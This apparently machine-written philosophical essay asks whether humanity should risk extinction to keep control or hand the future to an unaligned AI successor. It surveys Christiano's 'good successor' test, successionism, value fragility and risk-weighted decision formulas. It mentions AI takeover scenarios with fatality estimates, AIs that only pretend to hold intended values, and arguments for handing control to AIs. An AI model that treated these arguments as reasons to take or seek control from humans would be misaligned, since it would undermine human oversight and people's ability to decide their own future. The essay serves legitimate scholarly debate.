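# Whether humanity should risk extinction or hand the future to other value systems

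## The choice between risking extinction and handing over the future

Humanity may one day have to choose between trying to keep control of its long-run future, at some risk of extinction, and handing lasting control to a successor. A successor is any agent or civilisation that would steer the future in humanity's place, and its value system (what it ultimately wants the world to be like) would differ from the human one. Most writers on the question picture the successor as an artificial intelligence, though much of the reasoning also applies to aliens, or to other humans with very different ideals.

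The question grew out of work on AI alignment. An aligned AI tries to do what the people it serves want, so they keep control. An unaligned AI pursues its own aims, which may be good, bad or worthless by human standards. If alignment turns out to be very hard, people could refuse to build unaligned AI and wait until they can build an aligned one, but civilisation could destroy itself in the meantime. The stakes are high because a civilisation starting from Earth could eventually use the enormous number of stars and galaxies in the reachable universe, and whoever is in control when that expansion begins may decide how they are used.

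### Christiano's good successor

Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, put numbers on the choice in a 2018 post, *When is unaligned AI morally valuable?* He supposes that AI systems built by humans spread throughout the universe and achieve their goals, and he gives two different reasons why that might be good. The systems might be aligned and achieve what humans want, or they might flourish on their own terms, with preferences unlike human ones, and humans might still be glad of it. Christiano works mostly on alignment and treats the flourishing of an unaligned AI as a plausible plan B.

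He calls an AI a good successor if he would rather give it control of the world than accept a gamble with a 10% chance of extinction and a 90% chance of aligned AI. A competent aligned AI trivially qualifies, since humans would give up no control by putting it in charge, so the interesting candidates are all unaligned. He is mainly concerned with whether humans would appreciate what the successor did with all the other stars and galaxies, rather than with what would happen on Earth.

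Christiano uses the 10% as a threshold and does not claim that holding out for aligned AI would carry a one-in-ten risk of extinction. *Philosophical Cyborg (Part 2)...or, The Good Successor*, a 2023 essay written partly with GPT-4, points out that he gives little support for this figure. The criticism is fair but minor, because a different figure would only change how many AIs qualify as good successors. The threshold is still demanding, since if extinction is worth nothing, the successor's future has to be worth more than nine-tenths as much as an aligned AI's.

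The gamble also has only two outcomes, while a real attempt at alignment has at least one more, in which the attempt fails and leaves control to an AI that nobody would have picked. Christiano mentions this danger elsewhere in the post. Including it makes a carefully chosen successor look better by comparison.

Finally, the definition depends on what Christiano would *prefer*, and preferences can depend on more than how much good the successor would do. Someone could prefer to give way to an utterly alien AI because fairness seemed to require it, even if they expected the universe to be somewhat worse as a result.

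### Two gambles with extinction

People who talk of risking extinction for the sake of the future can mean nearly opposite things.

One is the gamble for control, in which humanity accepts some chance of extinction to stay in charge, although handing over would be safer. Christiano's definition describes this gamble. Someone building AI at a big lab made a similar comparison in a conversation that the writer Ruxandra Teslo describes in *Handing over humanity* (2026). He expected a (hopefully benevolent) AI to rule humanity permanently, which he did not want but thought much better than everyone dying. This was hardly a choice, though, because he also thought nobody could now stop superintelligence.

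The other is the gamble for a better successor, in which humanity accepts a risk of extinction, or even certain extinction, so that something superior can rule. In *“AI Successionism” Is Dangerously Misleading* (2026), the philosopher Émile Torres quotes the news site Vox's definition of "AI successionists" as people who regard AI as humanity's rightful heir, think it wrong to align AI with human values, and would hand over the world even if humanity goes extinct. Teslo's example is an essay by Ginevra Lily Davis, in which humans are an intermediate step whose purpose was to create what comes next. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) notes that some successionists explicitly oppose human torment and destruction but remain open to a future in which digital species replace humanity as it now exists.

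The quality of the successor has opposite effects in these two gambles. Someone who expects AIs to use the galaxies very well has little reason to gamble for control, since the alternative is already good, but has some reason to gamble for a better successor. Someone who expects nothing of value from AIs should accept quite a high risk to keep control, but should see no reason to risk extinction for a replacement.

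Believing in good successors also does not commit anyone to successionism. The successor Christiano describes may be somewhat worse than an aligned AI and still be worth choosing, because choosing it avoids a risk of extinction. Successionists need the stronger claim that the successor would do better than humanity would with aligned AI, and by enough to outweigh whatever happens to humans.

Torres writes that many people in Silicon Valley reject succession by newly built machines but hope that existing humans will merge with machines or upload their minds to computers. Torres counts this as another way of ending the species, while its supporters would say that humanity had only changed its body. The question of who controls the future depends less on biology than on whether the uploaded minds would still want what people want now. The values of an upload living at a thousand times human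 speed in an artificial world might change a great deal.

### Extinction, replacement and loss of control

In the strict sense, extinction means that humanity ends and leaves behind no successor that it created. A nuclear war would cause extinction if it killed everyone before anyone had built a machine that could carry on alone. Much talk of "extinction from AI" is instead about replacement, in which humanity or its control ends but a successor remains. An example is an AI that kills everyone and then spreads through the galaxies in pursuit of its own aims.

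The war and the takeover are equally bad for the people who die, but they may differ greatly for the rest of the universe. After the war, the stars stay empty or open to whatever evolves later or arrives from elsewhere, whereas after the takeover the AI controls them. One commenter on Christiano's post concluded that if valuable alien life could exist in the region, an expanding AI with no moral value would be much worse than nuclear self-destruction.

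Some people welcome replacement. In October 2026 Elon Musk posted that spreading superintelligence to the stars was "a great success condition for a biological bootloader", a bootloader being the small program that starts a computer and then gives way to the main system. Many readers took him to mean that machines should replace the species, according to Torres (2026), in *Would the Singularity Foment War?*

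Humanity can also lose control without any deaths, with people living perhaps in great comfort while an AI decides where civilisation goes. In *We Should Hand Off To Morally Reflective AIs*, the pseudonymous blogger Bentham's Bulldog (2026) recommends a future of this kind. AIs that reflect carefully on moral questions would make most high-stakes decisions, and humans could keep the resources near Earth while the AIs directed distant regions of space towards whatever is most valuable. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* treats succession as the loss of humanity's ability to set its own goals, which people can lose while keeping everything else.

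Christiano sets aside what happens on Earth, so under his definition a violent takeover scores about the same as a peaceful one if the same AI ends up with the same galaxies. This is a reasonable way to isolate one question, but it leaves out most of what the people alive at the time would care about.

Torres doubts that peaceful coexistence would last, because in a world run by digital posthumans, ordinary humans would be useless and would go on consuming resources, so there would be no reason to keep them. This argument assumes that the new rulers put no weight on human lives. Rulers who put even a little weight on them could easily spare the resources, since Earth is tiny compared with everything else within reach. Whether humans survive a handover therefore depends heavily on what the new rulers want.

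Some would also deny that replacement is an ending. In *Who Are Your "Descendants"?*, the economist Robin Hanson argues that advanced AIs are literally humanity's descendants under Darwinian theory, which counts as a descendant any later thing that is similar to the earlier thing that caused it. Culture can carry this similarity as well as DNA can, and AIs are now inheriting human culture wholesale. He adds that evolved creatures tend to indulge their descendants even when the descendants differ from them.

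Hanson accepts that, by this definition, a pebble kicked into other pebbles has descendants too. Descent alone is therefore no reason to hand anything over, and Hanson adds further tests: the descendants most worth indulging inherit more features, need more support, do the least harm to other descendants and are likely to spread. An AI that wiped out humanity would do badly on the harm test.

### A being that matters and a being with good aims

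Christiano separates two properties that people tend to conflate. An AI might be a moral patient, meaning its welfare matters for its own sake, for instance because it can suffer. It might also have aims that it would be good to fulfill. He thinks the two properties are related in a complex and subtle way, but that the long-run future depends mostly on the aims.

A being can matter morally without being fit to control the future. A cruel dictator, for example, is a moral patient, and torturing him would be wrong, but so would giving him a galaxy. Conversely, one can imagine an AI that has no experiences but fills the stars with flourishing creatures.

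Christiano suspects that the urge to be happy for AI descendants whatever they do comes from comparing them to children. He writes that comparing them to corporations would be just as accurate, and imagines an automated PepsiCo spreading through the universe and doing its own strange analogue of maximising profit. He thinks neither comparison is good, but the PepsiCo one is useful because it shows how much of the optimism came from comparing AIs to children.

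He also worries about manipulation. Developers will be able to optimise AI systems to seem sympathetic, and a PepsiCo-like AI could become better than humans at seeming human. Anyone who doubted it would look like a moral monster. He acknowledges that people could just as possibly make the opposite error and deny moral concern to AIs that deserve it, since humans have a long record of cruelty to creatures that deserved better. Bradley and Saad (2025) argue in *AI Alignment vs. AI Ethical Treatment* that these dangers interact, and that if people create AIs that merit moral consideration, it will be extremely hard to avoid both mistreating them and losing out to unaligned ones. An AI's moral status therefore affects how humans may test, restrain or reshape it, but does not give it a claim to the reachable universe.

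In practice, however, a decision about the welfare of digital minds could also determine who controls the future. One route Bentham's Bulldog favours is to give digital minds economic and political rights. Because such minds could be so numerous, they would eventually make nearly all decisions. A society could grant these rights out of concern for how digital minds are treated, and so hand over the future without having asked what they would do with it.

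*Analyzing the moral value of unaligned AIs* challenges the distinction at a more basic level. A total utilitarian wants the largest possible sum of welfare, regardless of whose it is. If welfare consists of satisfied preferences, then AIs that are moral patients and get what they want add to that sum. On this view, it matters little in itself whether those AIs share human preferences.

For a utilitarian, how much value an AI would add depends on its aims, because they determine what it would do with its resources. One contented AI running a galaxy of lifeless machinery would add very little to total welfare, and an AI that reached its goals by creating billions of suffering workers would reduce it. In the comments under his post, Christiano considered an AI that wants many objects of some kind to exist, where these happen to be conscious and to have valuable experiences. He would still not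 expect a significant amount of value, because no one would be optimising for it.

That reply is strongest if a single agent with definite goals runs everything. Another commenter pointed out that the future might instead belong to a society that nobody steers, made up of artificial creatures with inconsistent preferences and rich experiences. In that world, what the creatures feel could matter more than any of their goals.

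### Whether a good successor is aligned by definition

A commenter under the post thought that Christiano's question was not a real one, because people can only judge a successor by their own values. If they would welcome the future it creates, then at some level its values agree with theirs, and it is aligned whether or not anyone designed it to be. On this view, a supposedly unaligned AI has moral value only if it is in fact aligned.

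In *Clarifying “AI Alignment”* (2018), Christiano calls an AI aligned with a person, H, when it is trying to do what H wants it to do. He means this *de dicto*, so the AI's aim is to do whatever H wants, under that description. On the *de re* reading, the AI would be aiming at the particular thing H does want, for whatever reason. In his example, an AI thinks H likes apples and goes out to buy some, but H really prefers oranges. The AI is still aligned because it was trying to do what H wanted.

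In the reverse case, an AI that doesn't care about H loves oranges and fills the kitchen with them, which delights H. This AI is unaligned, but it is a good successor as far as fruit is concerned.

The commenter accepted that this cleared up the confusion, but replied that the *de re* sense must then be the one that counts, since moral worth depends on what the AI actually does. This seems right as a point about the value of outcomes, but it restates the original question without answering it. The question is still which AIs that are not trying to serve humans would produce a future that humans could endorse.

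The narrow sense also captures a practical difference that the broad one does not. If H comes to prefer pears, the aligned AI will switch to buying pears, and might well have asked beforehand, while the orange-lover will keep buying oranges. People who misjudged a successor could not reverse a decision to give it lasting control of the universe, which is the main reason Christiano would still prefer an aligned AI to an unaligned one that is probably good.

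Agreement in values is a loose notion. The objector grants that people can value another creature's pleasure without enjoying the same things. A different commenter suggested that good successors agree with humans about meta-preferences. Under this proposal, a person asks whether they could imagine wanting what the successor wants if only inessential facts about themselves were different. This test could admit all sorts of strange civilisations or only near-copies of humanity, depending on how many facts count as essential, and he had no good account of which ones do.

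Alignment in Christiano's sense does not guarantee that people stay in control either, because they can ask the AI to take over. Teslo discusses an essay by the blogger Scott Alexander, who would be willing to tell a godlike and fully aligned AI to "please arrange the world as you see fit". An AI that carried out this request would be doing what its users wanted and would also become their successor.

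Whether humanity should risk extinction or hand over the future depends on how likely extinction is under each option, how valuable the successor's future would be compared with one that humans direct, and what would happen to the reachable universe if humanity died out. It also depends on whether fairness to other value systems requires humanity to give way, what is owed to people alive today, who may decide for them, and how valuable it is to keep the decision open.

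## How much extinction risk would be worth taking

As a first approximation, whether to hold out for aligned AI depends on three values and one probability. Let *a* be the value of the future under aligned AI, *v* the value of the successor's future, and *e* the value of whatever follows extinction. Let *p* be the chance that holding out ends in extinction.

Handing over yields *v*. The gamble yields *a* with probability 1 − *p* and *e* with probability *p*, so its expected value (the average of the possible values, weighted by their probabilities) is (1 − *p*)*a* + *pe*. This is higher than *v* whenever

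*p* < (*a* − *v*) / (*a* − *e*).

The fraction on the right is the break-even risk, which is the loss from handing over the future divided by the loss from extinction. If handing over would be half as bad as extinction, a gamble with less than a 50% chance of extinction is worth taking.

The break-even risk depends only on the ratio of the two losses. A universe with a thousand times as many usable galaxies would multiply both losses by a thousand and leave the break-even risk unchanged. The choice of units is therefore arbitrary, and the simplest is *a* = 1 and *e* = 0, which makes the break-even risk 1 − *v*. A break-even risk of 10% then corresponds to *v* = 0.9, the value that Christiano's test requires.

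If the successor is worth 0.5, the break-even risk is 50%, and if it is worth 0.25, the break-even risk is 75%. A successor could also create a future worse than nothing, for instance one with more suffering than good. At *v* = −0.2, the formula gives 120%. Since a risk can't exceed 100%, even certain extinction would be better than handing over the future.

A commenter on Christiano's post said they could be fairly content with an AI that fills the universe with paperclips, since human civilisation would at least have left a permanent mark. Christiano thought the disagreement was mostly quantitative. If paperclips are halfway in value between extinction and flourishing, he argued, avoiding them is still nearly as important as avoiding extinction. The commenter replied that if paperclips are 99% of the way to flourishing, they are pretty good. The break-even extinction risk is 50% in the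 first case and 1% in the second.

### When extinction is worth something

Setting *e* at zero assumes that nothing good would happen in this part of the universe without humanity or its creations. If other life might one day use the same stars well, *e* is higher. If *e* is 0.3, extinction loses 0.7 instead of 1, and every break-even risk goes up. For a successor worth 0.25, the break-even risk becomes 0.75/0.7, or 107%, which means that even certain extinction would be better than handing over the future.

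This result is uncomfortable because a successor worth 0.25 still has value, but it would use the galaxies less well than whoever came along after humanity. A successor therefore has to be worth more than *e*, not just more than nothing. These calculations cover only the long-run use of the universe, and some duties to people now alive may not fit into any calculation.

The gamble for a better successor has a mirror-image formula. Suppose humanity could keep control safely, with value *a*, or try to build something superior, with a chance *r* that the attempt ends in extinction and leaves nothing behind. The attempt is worth (1 − *r*)*v* + *re*, which exceeds *a* when *r* is below

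*r\** = (*v* − *a*) / (*v* − *e*).

If *v* is smaller than *a*, *r\** is negative and no risk is worth taking. With *a* = 1 and *e* = 0, a successor 10% better than aligned AI justifies a risk of about 9%, one twice as good justifies 50% and one ten times as good justifies 90%. Successionists who would accept very large risks are therefore right only if the successor would be many times better than anything humans would do with aligned AI.

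A plan in which all humans die but the successor is certain to survive involves no extinction in the strict sense, so *r* is zero and the plan scores higher whenever *v* is greater than *a*. Anyone who objects to the plan has to either count the deaths as part of *v* or say that the calculation leaves out something important.

### Christiano's guess about unaligned AI

Christiano offered a number for *v* in the 2018 post, with a lot of hesitation. If forced to guess, he wrote, unaligned AI flourishing on its own terms recovers 25% of the expected value people lose by building unaligned AI. He added that more thought could move his estimate down to 0% or up to more than 90%.

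If the lost value is the whole gap between aligned AI and a worthless universe, the average unaligned AI is worth a quarter as much as aligned AI. It would then fail his own test by a wide margin, and humanity should accept up to a 75% risk of extinction rather than settle for it.

Some unaligned AIs may qualify even if their average value is 0.25. None would if each were worth 0.25, but one in four would if a quarter were as good as aligned AI and the rest were worthless. As long as none is worse than worthless, at most 28% can reach 0.9, because a larger share would pull the average above 0.25. Christiano thinks that some unaligned AIs are good successors and that, if there are any, there are probably lots. A handover would then make sense only if people could identify the good successors.

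His range matters more than his guess because its two ends lead to different conclusions. At 0%, any risk of extinction short of certainty is worth taking. Above 90%, even the average unaligned AI passes the test, and humanity should refuse a 10% risk of extinction.

### When the gamble ends in an unwanted AI

These sums still leave out the gamble's third outcome, an unwanted AI. Let *q* be the chance of that and *u* the value of the future this AI would create. The gamble is then worth (1 − *p* − *q*)*a* + *pe* + *qu*, and the break-even risk of extinction falls to

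[(*a* − *v*) − *q*(*a* − *u*)] / (*a* − *e*).

With Christiano's 10% chance of extinction, the original test required a successor worth 0.9. If there is also a 20% chance of an unwanted AI worth 0.25, his guess for the average one, the chance of aligned AI falls to 70% and the gamble is worth 0.70 + (0.20 × 0.25) = 0.75. A successor worth 0.75 would then be good enough.

The table gives the break-even risk of extinction under each set of assumptions, with *a* = 1 throughout.

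| Value of the successor's future | Extinction worth 0 | Extinction worth 0.3 | Extinction worth 0, plus a 20% chance of an unwanted AI worth 0.25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 10% | 14% | No risk is worth taking |
| 0.5 | 50% | 71% | 35% |
| 0.25 | 75% | Any risk is worth taking | 60% |
| −0.2 | Any risk is worth taking | Any risk is worth taking | Any risk is worth taking |

In the top right cell, the chance of an unwanted AI alone accounts for a loss of 0.15, more than the 0.1 that humanity would lose by handing over. In the row for 0.25, the unwanted AI is exactly as good as the chosen successor, so ending up with it is no worse than handing over. The 60% in that row is the original 75% applied to the remaining 80%. An unwanted AI therefore counts against the gamble mainly to the extent that it is worse than the successor humanity would have picked.

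In a comparison of *q* with *p*, an AI takeover counts towards *q*, because it is a replacement however many people die. That leaves *p* to cover only extinction from other causes, such as a war or an engineered disease. Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* estimates, in openly speculative numbers, that if misaligned AIs seize power, there is around a 25% chance of literal human extinction and about half of the people now alive would die in expectation.

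Christiano later guessed that there was a 22% chance of AI takeover and a 9% chance that most humans die for other reasons around the time people build powerful AI, which he treated as close to the chance of extinction. He added 15% for other irreversible mistakes, such as a permanent dystopia. If takeover is worth 0.25 and the other failures are worth nothing, the prospect is worth about 0.6, and a reliable successor worth 0.7 would be clearly better. He warned that the figures have about half a significant digit. They also reflect how he expects AI development to go, so a civilisation that waited and refused to build any unaligned AI would face different odds.

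Handing over can also go wrong, because people who cannot reliably build an aligned AI may not be able to build the unaligned AI they picked. If an attempt to install a successor worth 0.9 has a 20% chance of producing one worth 0.25 instead, the attempt is worth 0.77, hardly more than the gamble's 0.75. Christiano thinks that finding good successors is a separate problem from alignment and could turn out much easier or much harder. The case for a handover under this third branch depends on it being easier.

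### Aversion to risk

By expected value, a sure 0.9 and a 90% chance of 1 are equally good. Many people would take the sure thing, and some philosophers think that choice is rational even when the units already measure everything the chooser cares about.

Lara Buchak's risk-weighted expected utility is the best-developed theory of this kind. When a gamble has two possible outcomes, its value is the utility of the worse outcome, which is the least the person can get, plus a fraction of the extra utility the better outcome would bring. In ordinary expected utility theory, that fraction is the probability *p* of the better outcome. In Buchak's theory, it is *R*(*p*), where *R* is a function that rises from 0 to 1 and describes the person's attitude to risk. If *R*(*p*) = *p*², a 50% chance of an improvement gets a weight of only 25%.

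In Pettigrew's *Should longtermists recommend hastening extinction rather than delaying it?* (2022), a birdwatcher called Sheila can visit a reserve where she is sure to see 49 new species, or another where she has a 50% chance of seeing 100 and otherwise sees none. She enjoys each new species equally. The second reserve offers 50 species on average, but if she weights the 50% chance using *R*(*x*) = *x*², it is worth only 25 to her, so she goes to the first.

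Under the same function, a 90% chance of 1 in Christiano's gamble is worth 0.81, so a successor certain to be worth 0.81 is as good as the gamble. For a successor worth *v*, the break-even risk drops from 1 − *v* to 1 − √*v*. The new break-even risk is about 5% for a successor worth 0.9, 29% for one worth 0.5 and 50% for one worth 0.25.

However, the successor's value is also uncertain, and this can cancel the effect entirely. Suppose a successor has a 25% chance of being as good as aligned AI and is otherwise worthless. Its expected value is still 0.25, but choosing it is now a gamble between the same two outcomes as holding out for aligned AI. Everyone should prefer the gamble with the better chance of the good outcome, so the break-even risk returns to 75% however cautious they are. Caution favours handing over only if people know more about what the successor would do than about whether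 alignment will succeed.

Pettigrew uses the theory to reach a more alarming conclusion. He compares four futures: a long happy one worth 10¹⁹ units, an equally long miserable one worth −10¹⁹, and two worth very little by comparison, a middling one and early extinction. The happy future has a probability of 1 in 100,000 and the miserable one 1 in 10 million. Preventing extinction has the higher expected utility because the happy future is 100 times more likely than the miserable one.

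A moderately cautious person with *R*(*x*) = *x*^1.5 should instead prefer to make extinction more likely. For this person, the weight given to the happy future shrinks to about 3 in 100 million and the weight given to the miserable one grows to about 15 in 100 million, so misery outweighs happiness. Pettigrew remains agnostic about what to conclude from this, but he expects many readers to take it as a reason to reject one of the assumptions.

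So whether risk aversion favours gambling or handing over depends on which outcomes are possible. In Christiano's gamble, extinction is the worst outcome, so a cautious person leans towards handing over. If human control could also lead to lasting misery, extinction is no longer the worst outcome, and a cautious person may come to prefer it to human control. If the successor could create lasting misery, caution also counts against handing over.

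### Whose caution counts

People differ in how cautious they are, and a decision about the long-run future affects all of them. Pettigrew thinks anyone choosing for a group that might come to harm should give extra weight to its more cautious members. He imagines eight hikers roped together, whose leader cannot consult the others before a dangerous stretch. Five would want to go on and three would want to turn back. Pettigrew thinks the leader should turn back. On this principle, even people who enjoy risk should choose cautiously for humanity.

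Kowalczyk and Venkatesh (2024) explain the case differently in *Risk, Non-Identity, and Extinction*, a reply in *The Monist*. They argue that the leader should turn back because people should avoid exposing others to serious harm without consent. Their explanation also fits a medical case that Pettigrew's principle handles badly. It seems fine to perform a risky but beneficial operation on a consenting patient, even without knowing how cautious the patient is.

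They add that the principle breaks down when a choice affects who will exist. In their example, someone can have a child now, who would grow up cautious and might be very happy or very unhappy, or wait and have a different child, who would grow up loving risk and would certainly be moderately content. A cautious attitude favours the certain outcome and a risk-loving one favours the gamble, so whichever child the parent has, that child's attitude implies that the parent should have had the other. A handover would raise the same puzzle on a huge scale, since it would decide whether the future population consists of humans or of AIs whose attitudes to risk could be almost anything. Mogensen (2022), in *Respect for Others' Risk Attitudes and the Long-Run Future*, also denies that respect for other people's attitudes requires caution on behalf of future generations.

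Kowalczyk and Venkatesh argue that even a very cautious person need not try to hasten extinction. Someone who fears a long, miserable future could work directly against totalitarianism or factory farming. Trying to end humanity might make misery more likely, because voluntary extinction is implausible and other methods, such as wars or reckless AI development, could leave survivors in a worse world. This seems right, but it concerns deliberate extinction. A person who is simply cautious on their own account can still accept a sure 0.81 instead of Christiano's gamble.

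Another of Kowalczyk and Venkatesh's examples raises a possible objection to the theory itself. Every civilisation has a 70% chance of becoming a utopia, worth 100, and a 30% chance of becoming a dystopia, worth −100. With *R*(*x*) = *x*², this is a bad bet, so humanity would prefer extinction. It could die out at once, or first wait for a technology with a 50% chance of working that would let it prevent civilisation on a neighbouring planet too. Dying out at once scores −2 and waiting scores −15.5, even though waiting might prevent a second bad bet. Waiting scores lower because the chance of preventing the second civilisation adds a middling outcome, which takes more weight from the utopia than from the dystopia. Kowalczyk and Venkatesh leave open whether this is a good enough reason to abandon the theory.

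### Where expected value is in dispute

Both break-even formulas work only if *a*, *v* and *e* are ordinary numbers on one scale. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Decision-Making Under Uncertainty* covers several reasons to doubt that moral values can always be represented this way.

Some values may be incomparable. People might judge an alien civilisation to be neither better nor worse than a human one, but not exactly equal to it either, since slightly improving one would not make it the better of the two. They could then only give *v* a range. If it runs from 0.4 to 0.8, with *a* = 1 and *e* = 0, they should accept any risk below 20% and refuse any risk above 60%. For risks between 20% and 60%, the formula does not determine which choice is better.

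Infinite values are a worse problem for the formula. If aligned AI led to an infinitely good future and the alternatives were finite, any chance of that future would justify any risk. If all three futures were infinitely good, the formula would subtract infinity from infinity, which has no definite result. Christiano agreed in the comments that under total utilitarianism, taken literally, only infinite worlds matter, but he finds the theory unappealing and gives it little weight.

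Finite values also cause problems if they have no upper limit. Suppose a successor is almost certainly worthless but has a one-in-a-million chance of creating a future ten million times as good as aligned AI's. Its expected value is 10, so by the mirror formula humanity should accept a 90% risk of extinction to install it. Philosophers call it fanaticism when a large enough prize, however improbable, can outweigh any sure good. Risk-weighted utility does not prevent it. With *R*(*x*) = *x*², this successor is worth almost nothing, but making the prize another million times larger brings its value back to 10.

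One could ignore very small probabilities, but any cutoff looks arbitrary, and someone who ignores many small risks may end up running a large one. One could put a ceiling on value, but then saving a life counts for less if many others are already safe. There is even an argument for fanaticism. Suppose one could either give a certain benefit to one person chosen at random from a million, or take a one-in-a-million chance of giving all of them a slightly larger benefit. The second option gives each person better prospects, so it is hard to say that it is worse overall.

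### Comparing value across moral theories

People are also unsure which moral theory is true, and different theories can give very different values for *v*. Suppose someone is 80% confident in a human-centred theory, on which the successor's future is worth a tenth of a human one. They are 20% confident in a theory that counts all welfare equally, on which the successor's future is worth ten times a human one because there could be so many AIs. Extinction is worth nothing on either theory.

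Maximising expected choiceworthiness, as philosophers call it, means averaging across theories as one averages across outcomes. This requires a common unit, which the two theories don't provide.

If a human-run future is equally valuable on both theories, the successor's expected value is 0.8 × 0.1 + 0.2 × 10 = 2.08. This person should hand over, and should accept up to a 52% risk of extinction to do so. If the gap between the best and worst outcomes is instead the same size on both theories, the human-run future is worth 0.82 on average and the successor's 0.28, so the person should accept up to a 66% risk of extinction to avoid handing over. The person's beliefs about AI and ethics are the same in both calculations.

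The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy discusses several ways of choosing the unit. One is to look for values the theories share. If both theories value human welfare in the same way and differ only over whether AI welfare also counts, it makes sense to value a human-run future equally on both, and the first calculation is better. This doesn't work if the human-centred theory values something other than welfare, such as continuing a tradition. Equalising the gap between best and worst, as in the second calculation, treats the theories fairly in a single choice, but over a series of choices it can leave someone worse off according to every theory they take seriously.

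Others would avoid the comparison by acting only on the most likely theory. The person in the example would then accept up to a 90% risk of extinction to keep control. But this means ignoring a one-in-five chance of giving up a future ten times as good. The answer can also change if the human-centred theory is divided into several versions, each with a probability below 20%. Some philosophers reject the whole exercise and hold that what people ought to do depends on the true moral theory, regardless of what they believe about it.

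Averaging across theories also brings fanaticism back, as Baker argues in *Expected Choiceworthiness and Fanaticism* (2024). Suppose the person's confidence in the welfare theory is 0.1% instead of 20%, but the theory values the successor's future at 10,000 times a human one. With the human-run future as the common unit, the successor's future is worth about 10, so the choice depends on a theory the person almost entirely rejects. With equal gaps, that theory can add no more than 0.001 to either option, and the person should again accept an extinction risk of nearly 90% to keep control.

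## How much is lost when values differ

The break-even risk depends on how much worse the successor's future would be than one under aligned AI. That loss may not be proportional to how much the successor's values differ from human ones. A successor that agreed with humans about nine things out of ten might still create almost nothing they would value. It is also possible that humans would keep nearly everything they care about under a successor that wants very different things.

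### Yudkowsky's argument that value is fragile

Eliezer Yudkowsky, the founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argued in 2009 that value is fragile. He wrote that the future will contain almost nothing of worth unless it is shaped by goals inherited reliably and in detail from human morals.

He starts from the fact that people want many things from the future. They want conscious beings who enjoy their lives, whose experiences vary, whose feelings are about something real, and who learn and choose for themselves. These traits don't have to occur together, so a mind could have all but one of them.

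Yudkowsky's best-known example is a mind that lacks only boredom, the human dislike of repetition. It finds the best experience it can create and replays it across every galaxy it can reach until the end of time. Each replay is fine on its own, but Yudkowsky thinks the future as a whole would be close to worthless. Removing other parts of human values gives similar results. Minds that don't care whether their feelings are about anything real could feel that they had made great discoveries, or found the perfect lover, without doing either. If the missing part is conscious experience, a machine might make real discoveries with nobody there to enjoy them, though Yudkowsky wasn't sure that this was possible. He claimed that more than one such omission would make the future nearly worthless, but not that every omission would.

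However intelligent such a mind was, it would judge its goals by the values it has, and by those values the endless replay is no mistake. According to Yudkowsky, it would not need boredom for practical purposes either. An efficient agent explores for as long as exploring is likely to turn up something better, then sticks with the best option it has found. The human craving for novelty for its own sake is an accident of evolution. Even the hope for a strange and wonderful future is a human value, and such a future will come about only if somebody who has that value works for it.

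This may underestimate how long exploring would stay useful. An agent spread across galaxies could have practical reasons to keep learning for a very long time, which would make its future less monotonous. Still, people who want something only as a means usually end up with less of it than people who want it for its own sake, as the philosopher William MacAskill argues in *Better Futures* (2025), a series of essays written partly with Fin Moorhouse. For example, someone who loves owning books will usually own more of them than someone who buys them to be well read.

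The philosopher Joe Carlsmith sketches a more general argument for fragility. Two value systems can agree about almost all the choices people face today, when the options are few and familiar. A superintelligence would search through far more options, many unlike anything that exists, and the two systems may disagree about those. If they no longer agree at all, the future that is best by the successor's values will be no better by human values than a random arrangement of matter. Carlsmith doesn't consider the argument conclusive, because it doesn't establish when or why the agreement would fail.

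However powerful a successor is, it cannot cause a disaster if its ratings of all possible futures are close to human ratings. Suppose the best future is worth 1, and the successor's rating of every future is within 0.05 of the human rating. The successor picks the future it rates highest. At worst, it has overrated that future by 0.05 and underrated the one humans would pick by 0.05, so the loss is at most 0.1. A mind without boredom would differ greatly from humans on some futures. It might rate most human lives much as people do, but it would rate an endless replay of the same experience near the top of the scale instead of near the bottom.

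### The reply from human differences

In *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, Katja Grace (2022) objects that Yudkowsky's examples set a whole component of value to zero, so they are weak evidence about smaller errors. She compares values to human faces. A face without a nose looks badly wrong, but programs that learn to draw faces from photographs almost never leave out the nose. A child drawing from memory might, just as a person writing down human values from memory might leave out boredom. Grace thinks an AI that learned values from many examples could make much smaller errors, and she can't think of a slight one that would be catastrophic. She wonders, for instance, whether it would be a disaster if the AI valued satisfaction a little more relative to joy.

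She acknowledges that the errors could be larger if the AI has too few examples to learn from, or if training accidentally produces an AI that only pretends to have the intended values. In that case, its real values could be almost anything.

The comparison with faces works best for familiar situations. People ask face-drawing programs for faces like the ones in the training photographs, but a successor would have to decide what to do with a galaxy, with no examples of using one well. Its values could closely match human ones on everything it had seen in training and still differ on that decision. So the success of these programs is decent evidence that a successor's values wouldn't omit boredom by oversight, but much weaker evidence about the unfamiliar choices that would matter most.

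Grace's other reply does not depend on how machines learn. People would probably still disagree after any amount of reflection, so human values cover a region rather than a single point. Even one person could reach different values depending on how their reflection went. An AI whose values fell within that region would be no worse, in expectation, than some other human deciding the long-run future. That could still be a huge loss compared with a future run on one's own values, but the same loss could occur if another person decided.

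Carlsmith shows that it is hard to keep the fragility argument from applying to people too. Some of his friends would be happy with endless repetition, or with experience machines, which provide wonderful experiences disconnected from reality. If they still thought so after reflection, then by Yudkowsky's standard they would be no better than an AI that fills the universe with paperclips. Classical utilitarians, who want as much happiness as possible, could split into factions with slightly different ideas of perfect pleasure, each regarding the others' universe as a waste. AI Impacts' *Argument for AI x-risk from variance in human values* describes a utilitarian and a Christian who both work to reduce poverty today. With far more power, the utilitarian might replace humans with efficient pleasure-producing systems, the Christian might devote most resources to glorifying God, and each might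 see the other's future as a radical loss.

Taken to its limit, this reasoning implies that people should trust nobody except their present selves, since even reading a book could change their values slightly. Carlsmith doesn't go that far, and thinks a great many people would create a much better future than one full of paperclips. If people can differ this much and still create futures that others would value, some differences in values must be compatible with a good future. Anyone who thinks this is true of differences among humans but not of an AI's differences from humans has to say where the line falls. Humans have similar bodies, brains and ways of growing up, but Carlsmith notes that nobody has shown these similarities to be enough.

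### Value as a product

MacAskill models how one flaw could ruin an otherwise excellent future. He treats a future's value as the product of several factors, such as happiness, freedom and diversity, each scored between 0 and 1.

If five factors are each 0.7, their product is about 0.17, so a future that does fairly well in every respect has only about a sixth of the value it could have had. If each factor is 0.9, the product is 0.59, and each would have to be about 0.98 for the product to reach 0.9. If four factors are perfect and the fifth is zero, the product is zero, which is how the model represents Yudkowsky's future without boredom.

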